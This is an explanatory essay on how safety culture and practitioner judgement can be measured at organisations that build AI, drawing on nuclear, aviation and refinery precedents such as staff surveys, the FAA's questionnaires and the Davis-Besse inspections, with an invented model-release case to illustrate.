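# Measuring practitioner judgement and safety culture in organisations that build and deploy AI

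## What would be measured, and what a measurement must show

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and practices that determine how much priority an organisation gives to safety. The idea comes from nuclear power, and regulators there and in aviation and banking have spent decades looking for ways to assess it. The same problem now arises in companies that build and deploy AI systems. Tests provide information about a model, but people choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release it. Those people have deadlines and bosses, and they pick up the habits of their workplace. Measuring practitioner judgement and safety culture means trying to give this human side of safety a score, or at least a defensible rating.

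An invented case helps to distinguish the things that would be measured. A company has a new model ready to release. Under its frontier safety framework (the published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models), the model must not complete more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks. The model completes 17%, with a margin of error of five percentage points either way. The engineer who ran the test suspects that better prompting would raise the figure, and wants ten days to try. A rival is releasing a model next week. The head of release listens to the engineer for twenty minutes, asks for extra monitoring after launch, and releases the model on Friday. Three months later, nothing bad has happened.

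### Four explanations for one release

Practitioner judgement is the quality of the decisions that people make when they test, approve, release and monitor AI systems, given what they knew at the time. The three quiet months therefore show very little about whether the head of release judged well, since careful and reckless releases can each turn out well or badly. An assessor would have to reconstruct what the head of release knew that afternoon: the 17%, the margin of error, the engineer's doubt and the likely downsides of waiting.

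Alternatively, the judgement may have been sound and the company may accept a lot of risk. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is narrower. It is the maximum level of a particular risk that the organisation says it will accept, which here is 20%. Someone who ships at 17% may be doing exactly what the board wants, in which case any complaint should be directed at the board.

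Temperament, meaning a person's stable dispositions such as caution, impulsiveness or readiness to take risks, could also explain the decision. A more cautious colleague looking at the same numbers might have given the engineer the ten days. Unlike the company's risk appetite, temperament goes with the person to their next job.

Another possibility is that almost anyone in that position would have shipped, because the company treats an unclear result as a pass and engineers who ask for delays stop being invited to the meeting. In that case, the decision reflects safety culture, which is a property of the group.

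All four explanations fit the same visible event, so counting releases or delays cannot distinguish between them. But they need very different remedies. Training might fix poor judgement, but it would do nothing about a board that wants the risk. The four also affect one another. For example, cautious people may avoid companies with a large appetite for risk, and then a temperament test would partly measure the employer.

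### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its September 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. INSAG later updated its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) but stood by its general conclusions about the causes. The term spread before its meaning was clear. In the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the agency's director general conceded that the earlier reports left the term open to interpretation and gave no proper guidance on how to assess it.

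The 1991 report defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Nobody can observe a questioning attitude directly, so INSAG proposed to work backwards from visible signs, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, how managers talk to people who are worried about a delayed restart, how many work orders are pending, and how long safety systems were out of action. INSAG went into so much detail partly because it expected every manager in the industry to answer "But this is what we do already". It offered its list of questions for self-examination and warned against using it as a yes/no checklist.

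One problem with using this definition for measurement is that it describes only *good* safety culture, so a plant that neglects safety has no safety culture rather than a poor one. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, Guldenmund (2010) traced this to an "unhappy" marriage of terms, because people who study culture try to describe it without judging, while safety is inherently a value.

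The other, worse problem is circularity. INSAG wrote that safety culture requires people to carry out their duties correctly and with "sound judgement". But if sound judgement is part of the definition, we learn nothing new by finding that organisations with strong safety cultures make sound decisions. The IAEA's 2020 list of ten safety culture traits still includes decision making. That list appears in *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a review of US aviation safety by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body.

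Defining safety culture by priority avoids most of this. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2022), an earlier volume of the same review, describes safety culture as a reflection of the priority an organisation places on safety relative to its other goals. Every company gives safety some priority, high or low, so an assessor can compare companies without first deciding which are good. The wording also makes the trade-off explicit. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that an airline can be completely safe only by not operating. In the launch case, more safety would mean a ten-day delay and a head start for a rival, and the culture shows in whether people think the added safety is worth that.

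The IAEA has since widened its wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety issues", and added behaviours to the characteristics and attitudes. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the newer version and describe how the agency reviews documents and interviews staff to assess culture at nuclear sites. They also report the argument that such audits should be common practice at AI developers.

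### Schein's layers

Most answers to how deep such an audit must go start from the work of Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT. In *Organizational Culture*, Schein (1990) separated three levels of culture. *Artifacts* are things a visitor can see, hear or read, such as the office layout, the way people address each other and the company's records. *Values* are the principles and reasons that members state. *Underlying assumptions* are beliefs that members take for granted, usually without knowing that they hold them, and that shape how they perceive and think.

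In the launch case, the published framework and the twenty-minute meeting are artifacts. "We don't ship until we're sure" is a stated value. The assumption might be that any result that is not clearly a fail is a pass. Schein warned that artifacts are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A short meeting could mean that the team argues beforehand or that nobody argues at all.

*Organizational Culture*, an earlier working paper (Schein, 1983), explains how people stop noticing their assumptions. Someone, often a founder, proposes a way of doing things. The group tries it, and if it keeps working, people gradually stop thinking of it as a choice. By then nobody can debate it, and an interviewer who brings it up may meet a refusal to discuss it, or seem ignorant or even insane. Habits that a group learned in order to avoid something painful are especially stable, because the group never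 checks whether the danger is still there. Suppose the company once held a model back for a month and lost its largest customers. Never holding a model back again would start as a policy with stated reasons, but four launches later people would simply see it as how launches work.

Asking staff directly does not reach the bottom layer, because they would have to report assumptions they are not aware of. Schein thought that uncovering an assumption always takes both an insider who holds it and an outsider who asks the right questions. Guldenmund adds that members see their own culture mainly by comparison with a contrasting one. He also asks whether a second researcher in the same company would find the same assumptions, a question Schein did not address explicitly. Schein seems to have regarded his own readings as fairly definite, but a finding that depends on who did the interviewing would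 be a poor basis for comparing companies.

An organisation may also have no common culture. Schein held that a group needs some stability and shared history before it can have a culture, so an organisation with frequent turnover may have no overarching one, and units within a single organisation can have cultures that conflict. The launch company's evaluators and product managers could easily have conflicting cultures, and an average across the two groups would then not describe either of them.

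### Climate

Safety climate is what staff say, at a given moment, about the priority safety gets where they work. It is the part of culture that a questionnaire can measure. Guldenmund recounts that researchers in the 1970s used "climate" for the whole subject, that "culture" took over this broad meaning during the 1980s, and that "climate" came to mean something close to attitudes. He places climate at the level of Schein's stated values.

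Schein doubted that surveys could measure culture, because whoever writes the questions decides in advance which dimensions matter. If the launch company's weakness is how it treats unclear results, and no question covers unclear results, the weakness will not appear in the score. According to the National Academies, surveys represent culture only at the surface and at one moment. It is therefore a mistake to report answers about climate as a measure of culture, though Guldenmund thought climate might serve as a safety indicator in its own right if researchers established its validity.

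### What makes a measure any good

Psychologists call the attribute that a score is meant to measure a *construct*. Judgement, risk appetite, temperament and culture are all constructs, and nobody can measure any of them directly.

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another assessor applies it. In the launch case, two assessors who read the same minutes should give the decision roughly the same mark. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people and AI work together, lists further checks, including whether different versions of an instrument give similar results and whether its parts measure the same concept.

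*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. If the launch company's "caution" score rises because its safety documents got longer, the score is measuring document length. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two main threats to validity, taken from the psychologist Samuel Messick. The test may leave out part of the construct, or the scores may depend on something else. It also stresses that validity is a property of an interpretation and use of the scores, not of the test alone. For example, a staff survey could be good enough for choosing which team to visit first but useless for ranking two companies.

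In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety office used a general questionnaire about workplace norms. The National Academies judged that drawing conclusions about safety culture from it took "a considerable inferential leap", and the office switched to safety-specific questions in 2023.

Evidence for construct validity has to be indirect. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) describes the standard method, which goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Researchers use theory to predict what the score should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be, then test those predictions. A culture score for the launch company should agree with what interviewers hear, and it should not just measure how happy people are with their pay. When the theory is poor and the predictions fail, researchers can't tell whether the measure or the theory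 is wrong.

In a review first published in 2000, Guldenmund found few models of how safety culture relates to safety performance, and very few studies with evidence of construct or predictive validity. Most had established only *face validity*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, explains this term as measurements that merely look plausible.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts later outcomes, in this case accidents or unsafe decisions. If the launch company and others like it score low in January, they should have more serious incidents by December than companies that score high. Three months without an incident at one company is too little evidence to confirm or rule out predictive validity.

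Those outcomes are *lagging indicators*, which change only after safety has got better or worse. One example would be cyberattacks that criminals carry out with the new model's help. A *leading indicator* should change before the number of accidents does. In the launch case, the number of tests that managers waive or cut short might qualify. INSAG's 1991 list mixed lagging indicators, such as significant events, with leading ones, such as pending work orders.

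The Baker panel, which examined the oil company BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, found that relying only on lagging indicators impaired BP's ability to detect deterioration (quoted in Hopkins 2009). The panel also found that companies should not treat indicators of personal safety, such as injury rates, as measures of process safety, which concerns fires and explosions. An AI company would make much the same error if it cited falling complaints about rude answers as evidence about cyberattacks. However, the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Enhancing workplace safety* reports a "mixed and generally weak" evidence base for leading indicators, with stronger results in some industries.

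### Three claims in one

To call culture a measurable safety factor is to make three claims together:

1. Assessors can score it consistently.
2. The score tracks safety.
3. Changing what is scored changes safety.

Assessors can agree on a score that doesn't track safety, and a score can track safety even if changing what it measures wouldn't make an organisation safer. For example, two assessors can agree perfectly on the page count of a safety framework, which may have nothing to do with safety. The National Academies cite studies in which hospitals with more "mindful" front-line practices made fewer errors. Researchers associate such mindfulness with high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In another study, pilots who saw their airline's commitment to safety as genuine made fewer errors on audited flights. These results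 support the claim that measures of culture can track safety, at least in hospitals and aviation. They don't establish that improving the culture would reduce errors, because a hospital with enough nurses might have both mindful staff and few errors for that reason alone. Testing this would require changing the culture in some units, leaving comparable units as they were, and comparing the results.

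Causation could also run in the other direction. Guldenmund suggests that if managers change working conditions, and show repeatedly that the change makes people safer, the culture will probably adapt. Suppose the launch company gave its engineers a right to ten more days whenever the margin of error crosses the limit. Decisions might improve at the next launch, and after a few more launches, staff might start to see an unclear result as a reason to wait. The culture score would then rise too, but only after the rule had improved decisions.

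## Staff questionnaires and how well they predict accidents

The cheapest way to get a safety culture score is to ask the staff. Most work of this kind starts from a 1980 paper by the psychologist Dov Zohar. As Goldenhar summarises it, Zohar treated safety climate as something employees share. A researcher therefore has to collect many opinions, check that colleagues roughly agree, and only then average them into a score for the group.

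### Writing the questions

Survey writers mostly borrow questions from existing surveys. In 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed a questionnaire for its own safety staff. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team started with more than 700 questions from 13 existing instruments, including NASA's survey and the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50). Four researchers sorted the questions under the IAEA's ten safety culture traits and discarded those that fitted none, which left about 300. Specialists then rated from 0 to 100 how well each question measured its trait, and the team dropped any that averaged below 70, which left 146. Finally, staff representatives judged whether people in their offices could understand and answer each question, and 75 were kept.

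All of this happened before any employee had filled in the survey, so it shows little more than that experts found the questions sensible. The National Academies noted that the FAA had worked too quickly to do extensive statistical testing.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, could test more, because they had thousands of answers. Two of the three worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own body. They drafted 110 statements and asked nuclear workers to rate each one from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Then they used factor analysis, a method that finds sets of questions which people tend to answer alike, and ended up with 60 statements in nine sets. Typical statements are:

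- "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals"
- "My supervisor is usually available when I have a question or problem"
- "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns"

The statement about personal responsibility is nearly useless for comparing plants. The set of statements it belongs to averaged 6.54 out of 7, presumably because hardly anyone will deny that safety is partly their job. The set on management's commitment to safety averaged 5.07, which leaves much more room for plants to differ. Asking staff what their managers do, rather than how conscientious they are themselves, may therefore partly reduce the problem of flattering answers.

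The supervisor statement has a different weakness, because a supervisor can be available all day and still approve unsafe work. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) looked for this kind of flaw in 29 questionnaires, which had from 3 to 69 questions. Experts judged how much of each questionnaire was about something other than the employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. In studies that compared climate scores with past injuries, off-topic questions strengthened the link between the two, though the team had expected them to weaken it.

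The main cause seems to be questions about how dangerous the job is, which appeared in half of the questionnaires with any off-topic material. Roofers know their work is dangerous, and they get hurt more often than accountants, whatever their employers think about safety. Including such questions can therefore make a questionnaire a better predictor of injuries even though it measures safety climate less accurately.

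In 2022, the National Academies suggested that the FAA use a survey that probes how managers handle trade-offs between safety and other goals. For the company in the launch case, a useful statement of this kind would be something like "When a test result is unclear, we wait".

### Sampling and scoring

Morrow and colleagues obtained staff lists from the plants, including long-term contractors, and randomly picked about 100 people per site. They asked senior managers to encourage participation and sent reminders until at least 30 people at each site had responded. Of the 6,333 people they invited in the summer of 2010, 3,031 responded (48%), and 2,876 gave enough answers to use. These respondents came from 63 sites, 97% of the operating nuclear sites in the country, and averaged 46 per site.

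Researchers score a questionnaire by averaging each person's answers, then averaging those scores across people. They usually check internal consistency with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. For the 60 nuclear statements, it was 0.98.

The plants' scores for management commitment and for decision-making correlated at 0.93, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. A plant that receives separate scores for the two therefore learns little more than it would from one.

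### Checking that colleagues agree

Suppose two five-person teams at the launch company rate "When a test result is unclear, we wait" on a scale from 1 to 5. Both teams average 4, so they would look identical on a slide for the board. The statistic r_wg compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread to expect if people answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ², where σ² = (A² − 1)/12

In this formula, s² is the variance of the team's answers and A is the number of answer options. With five options, σ² = (25 − 1)/12 = 2.

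| Team | Answers | Mean | s² | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 |
| B | 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 |

An r_wg of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would give. A common rule is to average a group's answers only if r_wg reaches 0.70. Team A passes, so its average describes a shared climate, and a fairly good one. Team B is more divided than random answers would be, which gives a negative value that researchers usually treat as zero. Its average of 4 does not describe a shared view, because four people are content and one is not. If the unhappy person is the engineer who ran the cyberattack test, that answer may be the most useful of the ten, and averaging hides it.

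People can easily agree more than they would by answering at random, because they rarely use the bottom of the scale. In the nuclear survey, the standard deviation of people's overall scores was 0.79 on a seven-point scale. If we treat all 2,876 people at 63 sites as one team, r_wg is about 0.84, although this is somewhat inflated because each person's score is already an average of up to 60 answers. So agreement within a team doesn't show that the team has a climate of its own, since people across the industry may give similar answers.

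The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), deals with this by comparing differences between teams with differences inside them:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW)/(MSB + (k − 1)MSW)

MSB (the "mean square between") grows as the team averages move apart, MSW (the "mean square within") grows as teammates disagree more, and k is the number of people per team. Teams A and B have the same average, so MSB is 0 and ICC(1) is −0.25, which in practice counts as zero, meaning that knowing someone's team would not help to guess their answer.

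Morrow and colleagues report that, for the overall score at the nuclear plants, the mean square between plants (MSB) was 3.71 times the mean square within plants (MSW). With 46 people per plant, that makes ICC(1), the share of variation in scores that lies between plants, about 0.06. The remaining variation, roughly 94%, is between people at the same plant.

The plant averages are still useful, because averaging 46 people cancels out much of the individual variation. A second statistic, ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW)/MSB, measures how stable the group averages are. Here it is about 0.73, just above the usual cut-off of 0.70. If only five people per plant had answered, it would have been about 0.23, and a ranking of the plants would have been mostly noise. Team averages would have the same problem if teams differ as little as plants do.

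In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory report that a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups at one plant that they would have expected to differ. The scores alone can't show whether the groups were alike or the scale was not sensitive enough to detect their differences.

### Do low scores come before accidents?

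Researchers often describe safety climate as a good predictor of accidents. For example, He et al. (2019) write in *How is safety climate formed* that several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) have shown it to be a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. The meta-analyses do find a link, but it is fairly modest.

One of those meta-analyses, by Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke (2009), pooled 90 studies from factories, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces. Among individuals, the correlation between people's views of the safety climate and their accidents and injuries was −0.14, based on 27 samples with about 27,600 people. The minus sign means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents. Among groups, the correlation was −0.39, based on 13 samples with 421 groups. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common,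 here 2% for individuals and 15% for groups. Climate correlated much more strongly with safe behaviour, such as following rules and helping colleagues, at around 0.5 for both individuals and groups.

The same people often rate the safety climate and report the accidents. In the individual-level studies, 92% of the outcome measures were self-reports. Someone who is fed up with their employer might give the climate low marks and also remember more accidents. If mood were producing the link, the correlation should be weaker when researchers use official accident records. Among groups it was stronger, at −0.42 with official records and −0.21 with self-reports, though the self-report figure rests on only two samples.

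A bigger problem is that many studies compare a climate survey with injuries that happened *before* it, then present the result as evidence that climate affects injuries. Beus and colleagues analysed the two directions separately. Group climate correlated at −0.24 with injuries after the survey (11 results from about 450 groups) and at −0.29 with injuries before it (10 results from 251 groups). So injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries.

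The team calls this difference very small, and the margins of error overlap heavily, so it does not establish that injuries drive climate rather than the reverse. But the finding undermines any study that measures climate after the accidents. People who have watched a colleague get hurt will think less of their employer's safety practices, so a survey taken then partly measures the effect of the accident. Short staffing could also cause both the injuries and the poor climate, as it could in the hospital studies.

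The correlation also varies a lot between workplaces around the average of −0.24. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation mostly lies between −0.65 and +0.18, so in some workplaces a better score might even go with *more* injuries later. The correlation was more consistent for questions about management's commitment to safety, at −0.30 with a range from −0.41 to −0.18. If there is room for only a few questions, they should probably cover that topic.

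Predictions also got worse as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Managers leave and equipment changes, so an old score no longer quite describes the workplace. The team could not say whether a score becomes outdated after six months or a year. A five-year hospital study by Neal and Griffin (2006), which Morrow and colleagues summarise, suggests one reason the link between climate and accidents is weak. Safe behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate, which affects accidents through behaviour, did not.

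Accident counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that up to two thirds of US workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers in poor safety climates hide more injuries, the true link between climate and accidents is stronger than the published one. Underreporting also means that a company that persuades its staff to report every injury will look more dangerous for a while.

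### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Nearly all of these studies count personal injuries. In 2022, the National Academies quoted one of their earlier reports, which called for more research on how culture relates to process safety.

The nuclear study partly fills that gap. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011. Serious accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to analyse, so the researchers used less serious problems that happen more often. The table gives the correlations between seven of these measures and the overall survey score, with an asterisk marking those unlikely to be due to chance alone.

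| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations of safety problems made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
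| Staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, always in the expected direction. Only three measures correlated significantly with it in both years: shutdowns, chemistry, and findings about fixing problems. Staff accidents did not do so in either year, which fits the Baker panel's warning about injury rates.

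This is the best evidence of its kind, since it covers almost a whole industry and mostly doesn't depend on staff reporting their own outcomes. Still, a correlation of −0.27 means that the survey and the next year's shutdowns share about 7% of their variation. With 63 sites, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.02 to −0.49, so the true link could be substantial or almost nothing. (The leading AI companies number far fewer than 63.)

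Individual parts of the survey were even less dependable as warning signs. Staff ratings of training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but a year later the correlation was only −0.09.

The pattern could also have other explanations. The survey ran from June to August 2010, so staff at a plant that had problems that spring already knew about them when they answered, and the same problems may have recurred in 2011. Some of the outcomes are also judgements by NRC inspectors, who classify their findings in terms that overlap with safety culture. For those outcomes, the study partly shows that inspectors and staff noticed the same things, which supports the survey's construct validity but doesn't show that it predicts accidents.

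### The FAA surveys its own safety staff

The FAA's experience shows how hard it can be to get honest answers. In late 2019, after two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the agency surveyed the roughly 7,000 people in its aviation safety office, and about a quarter responded. The FAA did not publish the results, but the press obtained excerpts, which the National Academies reproduce. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure.

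Congress then ordered the agency to assess the office's safety culture every year through 2031. The 2022 assessment used the general workplace questionnaire that the National Academies thought was a poor guide to safety culture. 30% of staff responded. According to the National Academies, some staff found the questionnaire long and could not see how it related to their work.

For 2023, Worthington and colleagues shortened the questionnaire by giving each employee a random 20 of the 75 safety culture questions, two for each trait. Together, the staff still covered all 75, and the typical person finished in under eight minutes. The researchers invited 7,734 people and kept 2,879 responses, or 37%. That rate was higher than in 2022, but the NRC gets 70% or more in its own staff surveys.

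A low response rate matters most when a survey measures whether people are afraid to speak. FAA officials concluded from the 2023 results that staff feel free to raise concerns without retribution. If 80% of respondents had said so, the true share of staff could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, because 63% did not respond. The mix of managers and front-line staff among the respondents matched the workforce, which helps a little. But people who fear retaliation have an obvious reason to ignore a survey from their employer, and comparing job titles would not reveal that. We also can't say that things have improved since 2019, because the questions were different and most people skipped both surveys.

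To reassure staff, Worthington and colleagues had an outside contractor hold the answers. The FAA received only totals, and nobody could see results for groups of fewer than eight. However, each employee got a unique link, and weekly reminders went to those who had not finished, so some system had to track who had responded, and staff had to trust the contractor.

Anonymity can also make the results less accurate. The team asked people which office they worked in and deliberately did not check their answers against employment records. One office with 1% of the workforce accounts for 5.8% of the responses, or roughly 160 responses from an office of fewer than 80 people. Either the staffing figures are wrong or many people ticked the wrong office, by accident or to avoid being identified. In either case, a score for that office would mean very little.

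Shortening the survey makes small offices harder to assess too. The smallest ones returned about 17 responses each. If each person answered only 20 of the 75 questions, a typical question would get four or five answers from such an office, below the minimum of eight for releasing a result.

The respondents also rated the survey itself. Of six favourable statements about it, they gave the lowest score to the one saying that managers would make meaningful improvements based on the results. The exact averages are hard to interpret, because one of the unfavourable statements has a mean and spread that no set of answers from 1 to 5 could produce, perhaps because "don't know" counted as zero. If staff expect the survey to change nothing, that could explain some of the low response as well as fear does.

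The National Academies had much the same concern. They approved of the new questions but treated a survey as the first step in a conversation between managers and staff. They quoted an earlier report's description of the numbers as "the least important aspect" of assessing and changing a culture. By March 2024, they had seen no evidence that the FAA's most senior safety managers were learning from the results or acting on them, and they warned that those managers could not delegate the job to whoever runs the survey. Acting on the results may not be enough. In *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the FAA, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) say that many attempts to change safety culture fail because they lack strategies based on evidence.

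The National Academies also thought that an annual survey was too frequent, since the culture of a large organisation changes slowly. They pointed out that the NRC surveys its staff every three to five years, and recommended that Congress let the FAA spend the years between surveys on focus groups and on telling employees what it had learned. However, the finding that climate scores predict injuries less well over longer periods is hard to explain if culture barely changes in a year.

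A questionnaire probably measures climate, which shifts with the latest accident or change of boss, while the underlying assumptions change slowly. A survey every few years may be enough to follow the slow changes, but as a warning of accidents it would be out of date for most of the time between surveys.

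## Inspections, interviews and incident reports in nuclear power, aviation and banking

Assessors can also read an organisation's records, sit in on its meetings and talk to its staff, either alongside a questionnaire or instead of one. This costs far more than a survey, but it brings insiders and outsiders together, which Schein thought necessary for uncovering assumptions.

The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* describes how the agency assesses safety culture at nuclear sites. At least two safety culture experts spend two to three weeks on a review, using interviews, focus groups, observation, documents and a questionnaire. They combine the results into an "image" of the culture, then compare it with the agency's list of desirable characteristics. This order gives them a chance to notice something that is not on the list. A follow-up visit typically comes 18 to 24 months later. However, the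 operator has to request the assessment, and an operator that neglects safety is probably less likely to ask.

### What inspectors knew about Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and corroded through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, and it was bulging. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed.

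The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about several signs of a leak:

| Sign | Usual level | Before the discovery | NRC's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of reactor coolant | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute | Did not pursue it, as the limit was 1 gallon |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings in under three years | Saw no need for extra inspections |
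| Rust on radiation monitor filters | New filters every month | Monitors clogged hundreds of times | Called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |

In April 2000, the NRC introduced a colour code for performance, running from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the hole was found. The new system also kept minor problems out of inspection reports, so the leaks and rust stopped appearing in them. Because the NRC considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it harder to find evidence that the rating was wrong.

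According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performing plants. On the same day, the NRC reported that the corrosion there had reduced safety margins more than anything since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The industry's own reviewers were not much of a safeguard either. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews plants using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. In 1994, the NRC compared its assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and concluded that they were essentially the same. They may both have been right, since the leak rate did not jump until 1998. But two bodies that sample the same kind of evidence can miss the same problem, so their agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

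GAO points out that the NRC's inspections and indicators did not directly assess safety culture. The Davis-Besse case is therefore mainly evidence that good performance figures don't establish that an organisation is healthy. It doesn't show whether a proper culture assessment in, say, 2000 would have caught the problem.

### From documents to a finding

FirstEnergy commissioned such an assessment as part of its plan to restart the plant. The resulting report, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), is public, so anyone can follow how the consultants reached their conclusions, one of which was that decision-making at the plant was "a very top-down process".

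The consultants began with about 30 documents, including organisation charts, improvement plans and a new procedure for making decisions. They used these to work out who reported to whom and to choose 11 behaviours to assess, such as communication and how staff identify problems. Decision-making looked fine in the documents, and the consultants praised the new procedure.

They then interviewed 88 people for about an hour each. Every interviewee also rated the plant on four of the behaviours, using scales that describe the behaviour at each level. On such a scale for the launch company, the lowest level might be "we release unless someone proves there is a problem" and the highest "we wait until the doubt is resolved". Interviewers can then compare numbers, and the descriptions make people less likely to mean different things by a 4. In the interviews, senior managers said the managers below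 them did not know how to make decisions.

The consultants also used checklists to observe more than 50 meetings, shift handovers and other jobs. In meetings with senior managers, junior staff typically volunteered no extra information and challenged no assumptions. People talked more when the senior managers were absent. First-line supervisors hesitated to judge, without asking their superiors, whether the emergency diesel generators were fit for use.

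A finding like this is fairly convincing because the sources could have contradicted one another. It also offers an explanation that neither side would have given alone: managers made all the decisions because they thought their staff could not, so the staff got little practice.

The consultants also surveyed the staff, and 80% completed the survey. The plant's overall score for attention to safety was high. Yet after combining all their sources, the consultants concluded that none of the five characteristics they were looking for was "clearly evident". The survey alone would have led to a much more favourable conclusion. It did show, however, that managers rated attention to safety higher than other staff did, a gap the consultants had not typically seen at other plants. The plant's record on ordinary workplace safety was among the best in the US nuclear industry, another example of the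 Baker panel's point about injury rates.

But before the consultants arrived, they had read the official analyses of why the plant had missed the corrosion, and it is much easier to find a weak culture in a plant already known to have failed. They could also interpret the results quite freely. For example, staff scored very high on a scale of perfectionism, and the consultants suggested that this might reflect pressure to keep up production. A low score could just as easily have counted against the plant, as a sign of carelessness. A fairer test would send assessors to several plants without telling them which had been in trouble.

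### What changed afterwards

The NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart in March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years. An inspection that ended only a month earlier had found that the company's tools for improving its culture "had not been fully effective in some key recent situations" (NRC, 2004). The assessments had no pass mark, so it is hard to say what result would have prevented the restart. The NRC (2005) was still checking whether the company had corrected problems from its 2004 survey and assessment. Nearly two decades later, the NRC (2023) replied to a member of Congress who had written about low morale and too few security guards at the plant.

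An NRC task force made 51 recommendations for improving the regulator's own work, and the NRC changed its inspections to better detect declining performance. GAO still thought the NRC needed more ways to spot early deterioration. The NRC disagreed, but in 2006 it added safety culture to its routine oversight.

The NRC did this by coding its inspection findings. When inspectors find that a plant has broken a rule, they ask what contributed most to the failure and, if one fits, attach a code linked to a trait of safety culture. One code, "conservative bias", covers cases in which staff went ahead with an action because nobody had shown it was unsafe, when they should have waited until someone showed it was safe. An inspector would probably attach it to the launch company's Friday release. If the same code comes up often enough within a year, the NRC raises it with the plant as a pattern.

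The codes come from real events, cost little to collect and don't require persuading staff to fill in a survey. But they depend on inspectors writing up what they see. Davis-Besse would probably have had few codes before 2002, because inspectors did not treat the warning signs as findings.

The NRC has a procedure for sending its own culture team to plants whose performance has become much worse. The team starts with the inspection requirements related to the plant's known failures, and the NRC tells it to look for consistent patterns using interviews, structured observation, documents and case studies. This is close to what the consultants did at Davis-Besse, but it happens only after the plant is in trouble.

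The NRC lists nine traits of safety culture, including a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. The National Academies describe the IAEA's list of ten as a modest rewording of the NRC's. But an IAEA adviser told World Nuclear News (*IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*) that organisations struggled with guidelines that had similar aims but different structures, which made culture harder to measure. The IAEA began merging the guidelines in 2016.

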